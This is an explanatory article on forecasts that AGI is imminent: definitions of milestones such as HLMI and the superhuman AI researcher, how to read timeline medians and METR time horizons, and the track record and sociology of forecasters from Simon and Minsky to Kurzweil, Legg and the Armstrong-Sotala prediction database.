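# Predictions that AGI is imminent, and the psychology and sociology of the people who make them

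## What does it mean to predict that AGI is near?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Since the 1950s, some researchers and futurists have predicted that AGI is close and will transform the world. Such forecasts are common again in late 2026, and some give dates only a year away. Other writers study the forecasters themselves, and what besides the evidence might lead people to expect AGI too soon or too late. Loose vocabulary causes confusion in both the forecasts and the work on forecasters. "AGI by 2030" may refer to software that can replace AI researchers or to machines that can do every job on earth, and 2030 may be the year the speaker thinks most likely or the year by which the speaker thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving.

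### Four milestones that are easy to confuse

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, which leaves open what counts as "most". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI much more exactly, as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system could meet OpenAI's description but fail this one because it was too expensive, or because it was weak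 in a single profession.

The largest surveys of AI researchers use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, so an AI that outperformed all the world's lawyers and programmers would fall short of HLMI if no robot could wire a new house, which the survey's respondents predicted in 2023 was 17 years away. HLMI also depends on what machines can do, whether or not anyone uses them, so it could exist while nearly everybody still had a job.

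In the same survey, full automation of labour means that machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, although Sarma and colleagues describe the milestone as requiring economic deployment. As defined, it is very close to HLMI, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Yet respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and full automation of labour a 50% chance by 2116.

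Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates are about 70 years apart. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people who answered about full automation had first thought about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made the difficulties more vivid. Some may also have considered adoption, even though the question didn't ask about it. Because the two questions mean nearly the same thing, the gap is a good reason not to quote either date as "when researchers expect AGI".

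The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is a much narrower milestone, covering only the occupation that builds AI. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also forecasts an easier milestone and a harder one, both defined in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The easier one, an "Automated Coder", exists when a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The harder one, a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", equals or beats the best human specialists in almost every kind of cognitive work, and this is what the group means by AGI.

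A SAR need not be able to diagnose a patient or wire a house. People who watch for it mostly do so because they expect automated researchers to build everything else soon afterwards. That is a further prediction about speed, and it could be wrong even if the SAR arrived on time. Many AI researchers seem to have pictured a different order. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose from the "computer and mathematical" category more often than from any other.

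Predicted dates can also differ because forecasters have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, when it is widely used in products, and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. After American factories first adopted electricity, it took two to four decades for productivity to rise across whole sectors. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release.

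### How to read a timeline

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. A full timeline gives a probability for each date, so a single year leaves out most of it, even when the milestone is fixed. Here is an invented timeline from someone writing at the start of 2026.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
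|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 12% | 36% |
| 2029 | 9% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% (3% a year) | 68% |
| 2036–2050 | 17% | 85% |
| After 2050, or never | 15% | |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability of AGI passes 50 percent. The median is later because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive far in the future, so the distribution has a long tail on only one side. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 76 percent chance that it will end without AGI.

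Now suppose that 2027 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. The forecaster drops the 24 percent assigned to 2026 and 2027 and scales the remaining 76 percent up to 100. The new median is the date by which half of those 76 points, or 38, have accumulated, counting from the start of 2028. That date is the end of 2033, about three years later than the old median, although the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about how AI develops. A predicted date that moves later once is therefore weak evidence of bad forecasting.

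The best-known confusion of mode and median concerns *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. In a November 2025 note, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year" and that their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI as 2028 when the scenario appeared in April 2025, and his co-author Eli Lifland's as 2031. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030. The Washington Post compared his new median with the old mode, which made the change look bigger than it was. The Post and several other newspapers also compared the old mode with the date that the group's new computer model gave when every input was set to its median value, which is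 not the same as a median forecast.

Kokotajlo and his coauthors are partly responsible. They put the year in the title of *AI 2027*, and they concede that they did not report their old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and the scenario kept that date after his median had moved.

Combining many people's forecasts into one involves further choices. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three year-probability pairs, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, and averaged the curves. Their forecast of 2047 is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50 percent, which may differ from the median respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

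Some medians are also conditional. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts was 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that assumption an 80 percent chance of being true. If one person had given both answers, their chance of AGI by 2050 would be 80 percent of one half, or 40 percent, and it would reach 50 percent some years later.

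### What a time horizon measures

Many recent timelines are based on a measurement by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and used the human time to measure difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human time, that the model is expected to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent.

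A model with a 50 percent time horizon of eight hours should succeed at roughly half of the software tasks that take a human specialist about eight hours, such as speeding up a Python program by making it run on a graphics chip. The eight hours refers to the specialist's working time, not the model's. The same model's 80 percent horizon will be shorter, since models fail more often as tasks get longer.

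It is easy to read too much into a model's time horizon. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the test contains few very long tasks and that strong models have nearly exhausted it. Horizons are also longer for software than for some other kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen, and estimated that another Claude model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

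So no particular horizon amounts to AGI. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, find it unclear which horizon would correspond even to the Automated Coder, a much narrower milestone, or whether any finite horizon would.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers are the most frequently surveyed group. Grace and colleagues received responses from 2,778 who had recently published in six leading venues. These researchers know the technology first-hand, but forecasting is a separate skill from AI research.

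Leaders of AI companies see models before the public does, but they also have products to sell. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicting that AI will be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. It would be hard to judge from that wording whether the prediction had come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues give a little weight to what company researchers expect. They reason that if nobody inside the companies thought full automation of coding was possible by 2029, that would be a good argument against it, so the fact that some insiders do expect it must count slightly in its favour.

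Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. They are known for caution about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study in which superforecasters gave a sharp acceleration of AI progress a probability of 8 percent, while specialists in AI forecasting gave it 20 percent. But on the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question in spring 2026, the superforecasters' median forecast was slightly earlier than the experts'. Superforecasters' record comes largely from questions that were resolved within a few months or years, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that the skill carries over to unprecedented events.

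Forecasting groups outside the AI companies include the AI Futures Project, which builds models of AI progress and publishes its authors' probabilities, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a standing panel. Open platforms such as Metaculus pool predictions from anyone who registers. Futurists are writers who forecast technology in general, often decades ahead and as part of a larger story about where history is going. The inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best-known living example.

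These labels do not sort people neatly. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting programme.

### Three separate claims

People who predict that AGI is near often also claim that its arrival will be decisive for history and that they are specially placed to see it coming. *AI 2027* makes all three claims on its opening page. Its title gives the date, it predicts an impact "exceeding that of the Industrial Revolution", and it cites its authors' "experience at OpenAI" and earlier forecasting successes as reasons to listen to them.

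Someone can predict that AGI is near without predicting that AI will soon have large effects, and vice versa. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the two separately. Its experts thought it most likely, at 35 percent, that by 2040 AI would rank with a "technology of the century" such as electricity, and they gave another 35 percent to something greater still. Their median date for AGI was 2050, so they expect most of AI's importance to come before AGI. Someone could also expect a SAR next year and still think that laws, factories and habits will hold its effects to the pace of earlier technologies.

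The claim to a special vantage point needs the most care because only part of it can be tested. A privileged witness, as used here, is someone who believes that they live at the decisive moment of history and see it more clearly than others do. Such a person may have real advantages. Kokotajlo worked inside a leading laboratory, and in August 2021 he published a scenario that foresaw sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, although by his own account it also got many things wrong. That record is a reason to take his next date seriously, but a much weaker reason to believe that AGI will matter more than the Industrial Revolution, since he has no comparable record on such questions.

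Doubts about a forecaster do not settle when AGI will arrive. Someone may have an inflated idea of their own place in history and still be right about the year. And a researcher who writes "2047" on a survey form has forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) without claiming any special insight.

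## What did earlier forecasters predict, and what happened?

### The first predictions

On 14 November 1957 the economist Herbert Simon gave a talk at an operations research banquet in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and it was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". He gave no date for that, but he made four narrower predictions for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, one would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics thought had considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would also by then take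 the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. He meant this last prediction literally. Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him insisting that a program that simulates human thought is a psychological theory and not a metaphor for one.

The chess prediction came true thirty years late. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, on vastly more powerful hardware, according to the Conversable Economist blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon admitted in the talk that he had very few working examples to go on. One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. Another, which he and Newell had built with J. C. Shaw, found proofs of mathematical theorems. A manufacturer had a computer that designed small electric motors, and a machine at the University of Illinois was composing music. These were real achievements, but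 they were very far from covering the whole range of human thought.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected within months. In *On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell* (1958), he offered sarcastic advice to anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet: "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell, in their *Reply* (1958), took him to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist", and answered the three charges in turn. When a computer scientist asked Simon in 1998 where he had published the chess prediction, he called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, 1998).

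In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI. Simon's passage also lists jobs in which people would keep their greatest comparative advantage over machines: some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) finds that the predictions in Simon's essay about who would do which work "hold up remarkably well".

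Even in context, Simon's prediction was wrong. People could keep a comparative advantage at some jobs even if machines were better at all of them, just as a manager who types faster than her secretary still gains by leaving the typing to him. Simon also separated what machines could do "technologically" from what they would do "economically", so the natural reading is that he expected machines to be able to do any job by 1980, at some price. That falls short of HLMI, which must also be cheaper than human labour, but it still didn't happen, since no machine at any price could have replaced a plumber or a receptionist in 1980.

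In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. This assumed that it came within a century at all, which he thought it probably would. Good (1962) explained his reasoning in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Evolution spent billions of years on the human baby and only the last million of them on human forms, so he argued that the main problem must be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's potential would cost many times more but pose no comparable difficulty, and a baby Newton would cost only slightly more again. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a better one, and an "explosive development in science" would follow. He guessed that all this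 would happen by 1978 and cost around $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good said he might be wrong, and his description of what people would have instead fits a chatbot in 2023. He wrote that they would have to make do with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval, and that could also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though without much inspiration by gifted human standards.

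By 1965 Good was saying only that an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, was more likely than not to arrive before the end of the century. In 1970, when he published *Some future social repercussions of computers*, his date was "c. 1994 ± 10", sixteen years later than the date he had given eight years earlier. Any forecaster's date can be expected to slip somewhat as uneventful years pass, as the invented timeline in the previous section showed, but a slip of two years for every year that passed suggests that Good had also come to think the problem was harder.

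Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, was vaguer. In 1961, aged 33, he said, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." In 1967 he was more confident, writing that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s. The 1961 prediction is harder to judge because Minsky, who died in 2016, said only that machines "may" surpass us.

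The organisers of the Dartmouth workshop were as expert as anyone could be, and they had built things that worked. In 1955 they proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as language, abstraction and machines that improve themselves. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, find that the proposal was careful and broke the problem down well. They think an impartial observer would have trusted it, but write that "rarely have such plausible predictions turned out to be so wrong". Computers were already doing mathematics that only clever people could do, and nobody yet knew that things people find easy, such as seeing or understanding a sentence, would be much harder for a computer.

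Early AI researchers made a similar mistake about chess. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that finding the essence of great chess would mean finding the core of human intellect, so predicting a computer chess champion in ten years implied AGI soon afterwards. But when Deep Blue won at chess, it could do almost nothing else.

Armstrong and colleagues do think the organisers had reasons to be more doubtful. Philosophers had long pointed out the subtleties of the mind. A leading computer of the day, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected it to think had to assume that most of the brain's activity was unnecessary for thought.

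### The quotation in *Life*

In November 1970 *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "three to eight years", and said the machine would reach genius level a few months later, also according to Minsky. Minsky probably never made this prediction, the most extravagant of the early ones, but the quotation still turns up in accounts of AI hype.

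Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust Darrach's quotation of Minsky. Minsky denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and wrote a long rebuttal. In the 1990s he told an interviewer that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey and spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that his team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything, although Darrach described watching the robot hurry from office to office. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and wrote that Shakey, which could barely manage a straight corridor, could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth.

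Minsky's denial at the time is better evidence than his later memories. In the 1990s he recalled that he had shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy making a joke like this before 1977, or of Minsky endorsing it before 1981. By then optimism had gone out of fashion. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal, so exactly what Minsky objected to is unknown. It is safest to judge him by what he published in 1967, which was itself optimistic.

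Darrach also reported that other researchers found Minsky's timetable "somewhat wishful" and that many told him "give us 15 years", but these claims are no more reliable than the rest of his article.

### What the rest of the field expected

In the oldest known survey of experts on this question, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence said when they expected computers to show adult human-level intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50 years (percentages are rounded). The median respondent therefore expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022.

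More than a quarter of Good and Minsky's colleagues in the 1972 survey agreed that AGI would take two decades at most, so the two were not cranks, though they did not speak for the whole field. That quarter was wrong, and on most definitions of AGI so was the third of respondents who expected it by 2022. The survey is limited because it does not seem to have measured how confident respondents were and because it came after some disappointments. The field may have been more hopeful when Simon spoke in 1957.

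Only scattered testimony is available for those earlier years, and it probably overstates the optimism. Most early AI papers gave no timetable, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it, so most of the quotations come from optimists. Some doubters did go on record, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and another of the Dartmouth organisers. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future" and that people might never have to deal with them. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer, in which large groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. He also warned that forecasters tend to be too conservative, because they extend the past in a straight line while technology grows exponentially.

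At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who said he was no expert on computers. Minsky said it was still possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. (A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704.) Minsky also offered bets on how well the machine would one day read handwriting. Pierce called them "nice bets" but asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

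The most substantial critic was Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who wrote the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for RAND in 1965 and expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. He saw the same pattern across different branches of AI: a first success, then grand claims, then unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He expected the optimism of 1965 to end the same way. His explanation was that people understand ambiguous sentences and recognise objects by drawing on context and on processes they are unaware of. The computers of the time worked very differently, so their success on tidy problems was a poor guide to how they would cope with messy ones.

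Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient", especially since he had no background in the subject. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's report to be weak but concluded that it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers at the time rarely responded to it, and often misstated it when they did. His rudeness in comparing their field to alchemy can't have helped.

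Dreyfus was right about the methods and schedules of the 1960s but wrong about computers in general. He often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the rule-based programs of his time. Digital computers now handle ambiguous language very well, using different methods. Someone who took his wording literally in 1965 would have forecast the next few years well but been badly wrong about the long term.

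It is also easier to pick out Dreyfus from the other sceptics today than it was then. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube had published an earlier attack on AI, which relied on a misuse of Gödel's incompleteness theorem and seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible while conceding that some programs already learned to play checkers. A reader could easily have started with Taube and concluded that the sceptics had no case. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have joined the optimists himself if he had spent under 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thinks he would have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce. He admits that nobody can really test this on themselves with hindsight.

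### After 1973

Confidence collapsed in the early 1970s. A US advisory committee had already reported in 1966 that there was no foreseeable prospect of machine translation of general scientific text, and the government had cancelled funding for the work. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple neural networks had severe limits, and funding for research on them mostly ended too. Around 1973 the US defence research agency DARPA cut its spending on AI, and a report by James Lighthill led the British government to end its support for AI research in all but two universities.

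Historians disagree about how bad things were. Nils Nilsson, a veteran of the field, considers roughly 1975 to 1985 boom years because of demand for practical applications. But the histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers knew how hard general intelligence would be. Danny Hillis arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a first-year student in 1974 and found "explosive growth". When he returned as a graduate student a few years later, the methods that had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems.

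Money and excitement returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task. One, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. DuPont used a hundred such systems. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Japan also announced a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers.

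The expert systems boom often appears in lists of times when people thought AGI was near. Muehlhauser thinks that is mostly a mistake, though he calls the evidence mixed. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with the question of whether researchers were on the threshold of "genuine intelligence", but most of it was about how hard it was to get even narrow programs to work. The best evidence is a later collection of published forecasts, which for the years 1971 to 1992 contains only three individual predictions of anything like HLMI, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. None of the three had much to do with expert systems.

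At a panel in 1984, near the peak of the AI boom, senior scientists warned their colleagues against repeating the overclaiming of the 1960s and introduced the term "AI winter". Simon, typically, was less worried. He told the magazine *Creative Computing*, in Staples's *Computer Intelligence* (1983), that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. This was a claim about what is possible and, unlike his forecasts of 1957 and 1960, had no deadline.

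### Dates near 2030

Moravec and Waltz had a new method for predicting when AGI would arrive. They estimated the computing power of the human brain, then extended the trend in computer hardware to find the year it would reach that level. The method requires no theory of how intelligence works, but it assumes that the software will follow soon after the hardware.

During the 1990s, a small group of futurists discussed the arrival of AGI on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. Many of them called it the Singularity, a term they got mainly from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In his 1993 essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge treated the creation of superhuman intelligence as the essence of the idea, and wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

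Ray Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that people who converse with it by text will be unable to tell it from a human. This is narrower than AGI, because a machine could hold a convincing conversation and still be bad at engineering. Kurzweil also published many shorter-range predictions in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. When Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers assess them, the predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate. These results are a reason to take the 2029 prediction seriously, but also to have someone other than Kurzweil judge whether it came true.

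Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, gave the most careful forecast of the period. Al Fin (2009) reported in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* that Legg expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028 and was 90 percent confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He too started from hardware. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, he gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028. He has told TIME that he first arrived at this forecast more than two decades ago.

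The interview was one of a series by the blogger Alexander Kruel, who asked 37 people much the same questions. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* defines the milestone as AI roughly as good as humans at science and mathematics, among other things. The median answers were a 10 percent chance by 2025, 50 percent by 2035 and 90 percent by 2070. Legg's prediction was only seven years earlier than the typical interviewee's.

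Legg still gives a 50 percent chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, but he now applies the date to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which would include developing new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. The year hasn't changed since 2011, but it is harder to say whether the milestone has, because "as good as humans at science" could mean as good as a typical person or as good as a scientist.

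### Is AGI always twenty years away?

Famous predictions are a poor basis for generalising, because people remember the most spectacular failures. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to avoid this problem by using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected the predictions from the literature for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of them gave a date for something like human-level AI.

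The predictions came in many forms, so Armstrong converted each one to a single year. If the predictor gave a range, he used the midpoint. If they gave a year with a 50 percent probability, he used that year. If they predicted only something weaker or stronger than human-level AI, he used their date unchanged, since there were about as many weaker predictions as stronger ones. Phrases like "within thirty years" required judgement because they could mean a range or an end date. Armstrong made these judgements alone, and he released the database in *AI timeline prediction data* with and without his estimates so that other people could make their own.

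Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be bad. Research on expertise shows that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of practice at forecasting AGI. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished between goals that need only "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and goals that need insight. Managers can often estimate the grind required, but insight is harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. They thought its great age suggested that it probably wasn't close to being solved.

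The results seemed to bear them out. Predictions from around the same time were often fifty years apart. The one visible pattern was that 34 of the 95 predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away. A popular explanation is that predictors prefer a date about twenty years away because it is close enough to make their work important, but too far away for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence for such a preference.

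They also looked at the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed, and found that the time between making the prediction and the date it named had much the same spread as in the rest. They concluded that current predictions might well suffer from the same errors as the failed ones. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because until AGI arrives, every prediction that falls due will fail, whether or not the forecasters who chose later dates know what they are doing. The failures also exclude distant dates, since a prediction made in 2000 that named 2050 could not have failed by 2012.

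### Do people expect AGI just in time to save them?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed that people tend to predict a wonderful technology will arrive at about the end of their own lives, just soon enough for them to benefit from it. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. Some people hope AGI will save them from dying.

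Armstrong and Sotala tested this on the 55 predictions for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. They subtracted the predictor's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. If the law held, the differences would cluster around zero. Only 12 of the 55, or 22 percent, were within five years of zero.

That test leaves open a looser version of the law, in which people predict any date for AGI that falls before their own death. If people did this, a 70-year-old would have to predict a much closer date than a 30-year-old. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned-up version of the same database, reports a correlation of −0.017, practically zero, between a predictor's age and the predicted time until AI. AI Impacts (2015) concludes that the law probably does not hold for human-level AI. Some individuals may still fit it.

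### The mislabelled column

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding was that experts do no better than amateurs. They compared 62 expert predictions with 33 from non-experts, and the two sets looked almost identical. In both, the most common prediction was about twenty years away. This similarity suggests that knowing about AI doesn't help people predict when AGI will arrive.

The finding came from misreading a spreadsheet column. Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, noticed that the public database had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. It did have a column for how each person had reached their prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries. Exactly 62 predictions carried that label. Grace wrote in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that, as far as she could tell, it covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts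 who relied on what experts thought. The other 33 included experts who had used a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column, but they had already repeated the result in their 2014 paper.

Some forecasters were put in the wrong group. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared among both the experts and the non-experts, so the comparison partly compared people with themselves. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was counted as a non-expert, and Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was counted as an expert.

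Armstrong then counted the predictions again, using AI Impacts' classification of the predictors. In the table, "AGI researchers" are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Predictors | Share who put AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Share who put AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
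| All | 36% | 22% |

Amateurs expected a much longer wait than experts did, so the claim that the two groups give the same dates is wrong. This difference doesn't show that the experts were right.

Armstrong's recount still found a preference for dates one or two decades away, but a weaker one. Every group except "everyone else" chose 10 to 25 years more often than other distances. But that window is 50% wider than the original one of 16 to 25 years, and it holds about the same share of the predictions. Among ordinary AI researchers, the share was only about a quarter. The finding that individual forecasts disagree widely and the test of the Maes-Garreau law did not depend on the faulty column.

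AI Impacts cleaned the database by removing duplicates, survey averages and entries that were not really about general AI, and by adding a few missing predictions, leaving 65 predictions. It also replaced Armstrong's midpoints, which could put predictions of "within about 100 years" and "in about 100 years" fifty years apart. Its main measure is the earliest date by which a prediction implies that AI is more likely than not.

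By that measure, the pioneers were unusually optimistic. All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, which was the median distance for the whole set. The probability of that happening by luck is 1.6 percent, the same as getting six heads in a row. Six predictions is a very small sample, but it suggests that later forecasters were more cautious, and that the complaint "they have always said twenty years" is unfair to them.

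Among predictions made since 2000, AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, with medians of 2033 and 2051. The median was 2030 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else, though each of these two groups had only six people. The dates alone don't show whether AGI researchers knew something that others didn't, or whether people who already thought AGI was close were the ones who went into the field.

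People who volunteered a prediction in public named dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. In the comparison using Kruel's interviews, the public predictions were 11 years earlier for AI researchers but two years later for AGI researchers. A selection effect would produce the general pattern, since someone who thinks AGI will take a century has little reason to say so publicly. Published predictions from any period therefore probably make its experts sound more excited than they were.

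### Whose predictions were they?

All these patterns come from a small and rather closely connected set of people. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions by origin, and about 70 percent came from three sources. Five came from the first AI scientists before 1971, 18 from the futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s or corresponded with those who did, and 23 from Kruel's interviews. The people who searched for the predictions had ties to the same group. MIRI, which commissioned the collection, had created LessWrong, where most of Kruel's interviews appeared, and one of MIRI's founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was one of the 1990s futurists. Searchers from a university machine learning department might have found quite different predictions.

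Earlier predictions of human-level AI may not all be about the same event. In *Update on all the AI predictions*, Grace (2015) found that some people used "human-level AI" to mean a near-perfect replica of a person, while others meant software that could do a worker's job for less money without resembling a person. She looked for the reasoning behind the dates, found little, and guessed that most were close to gut reactions.

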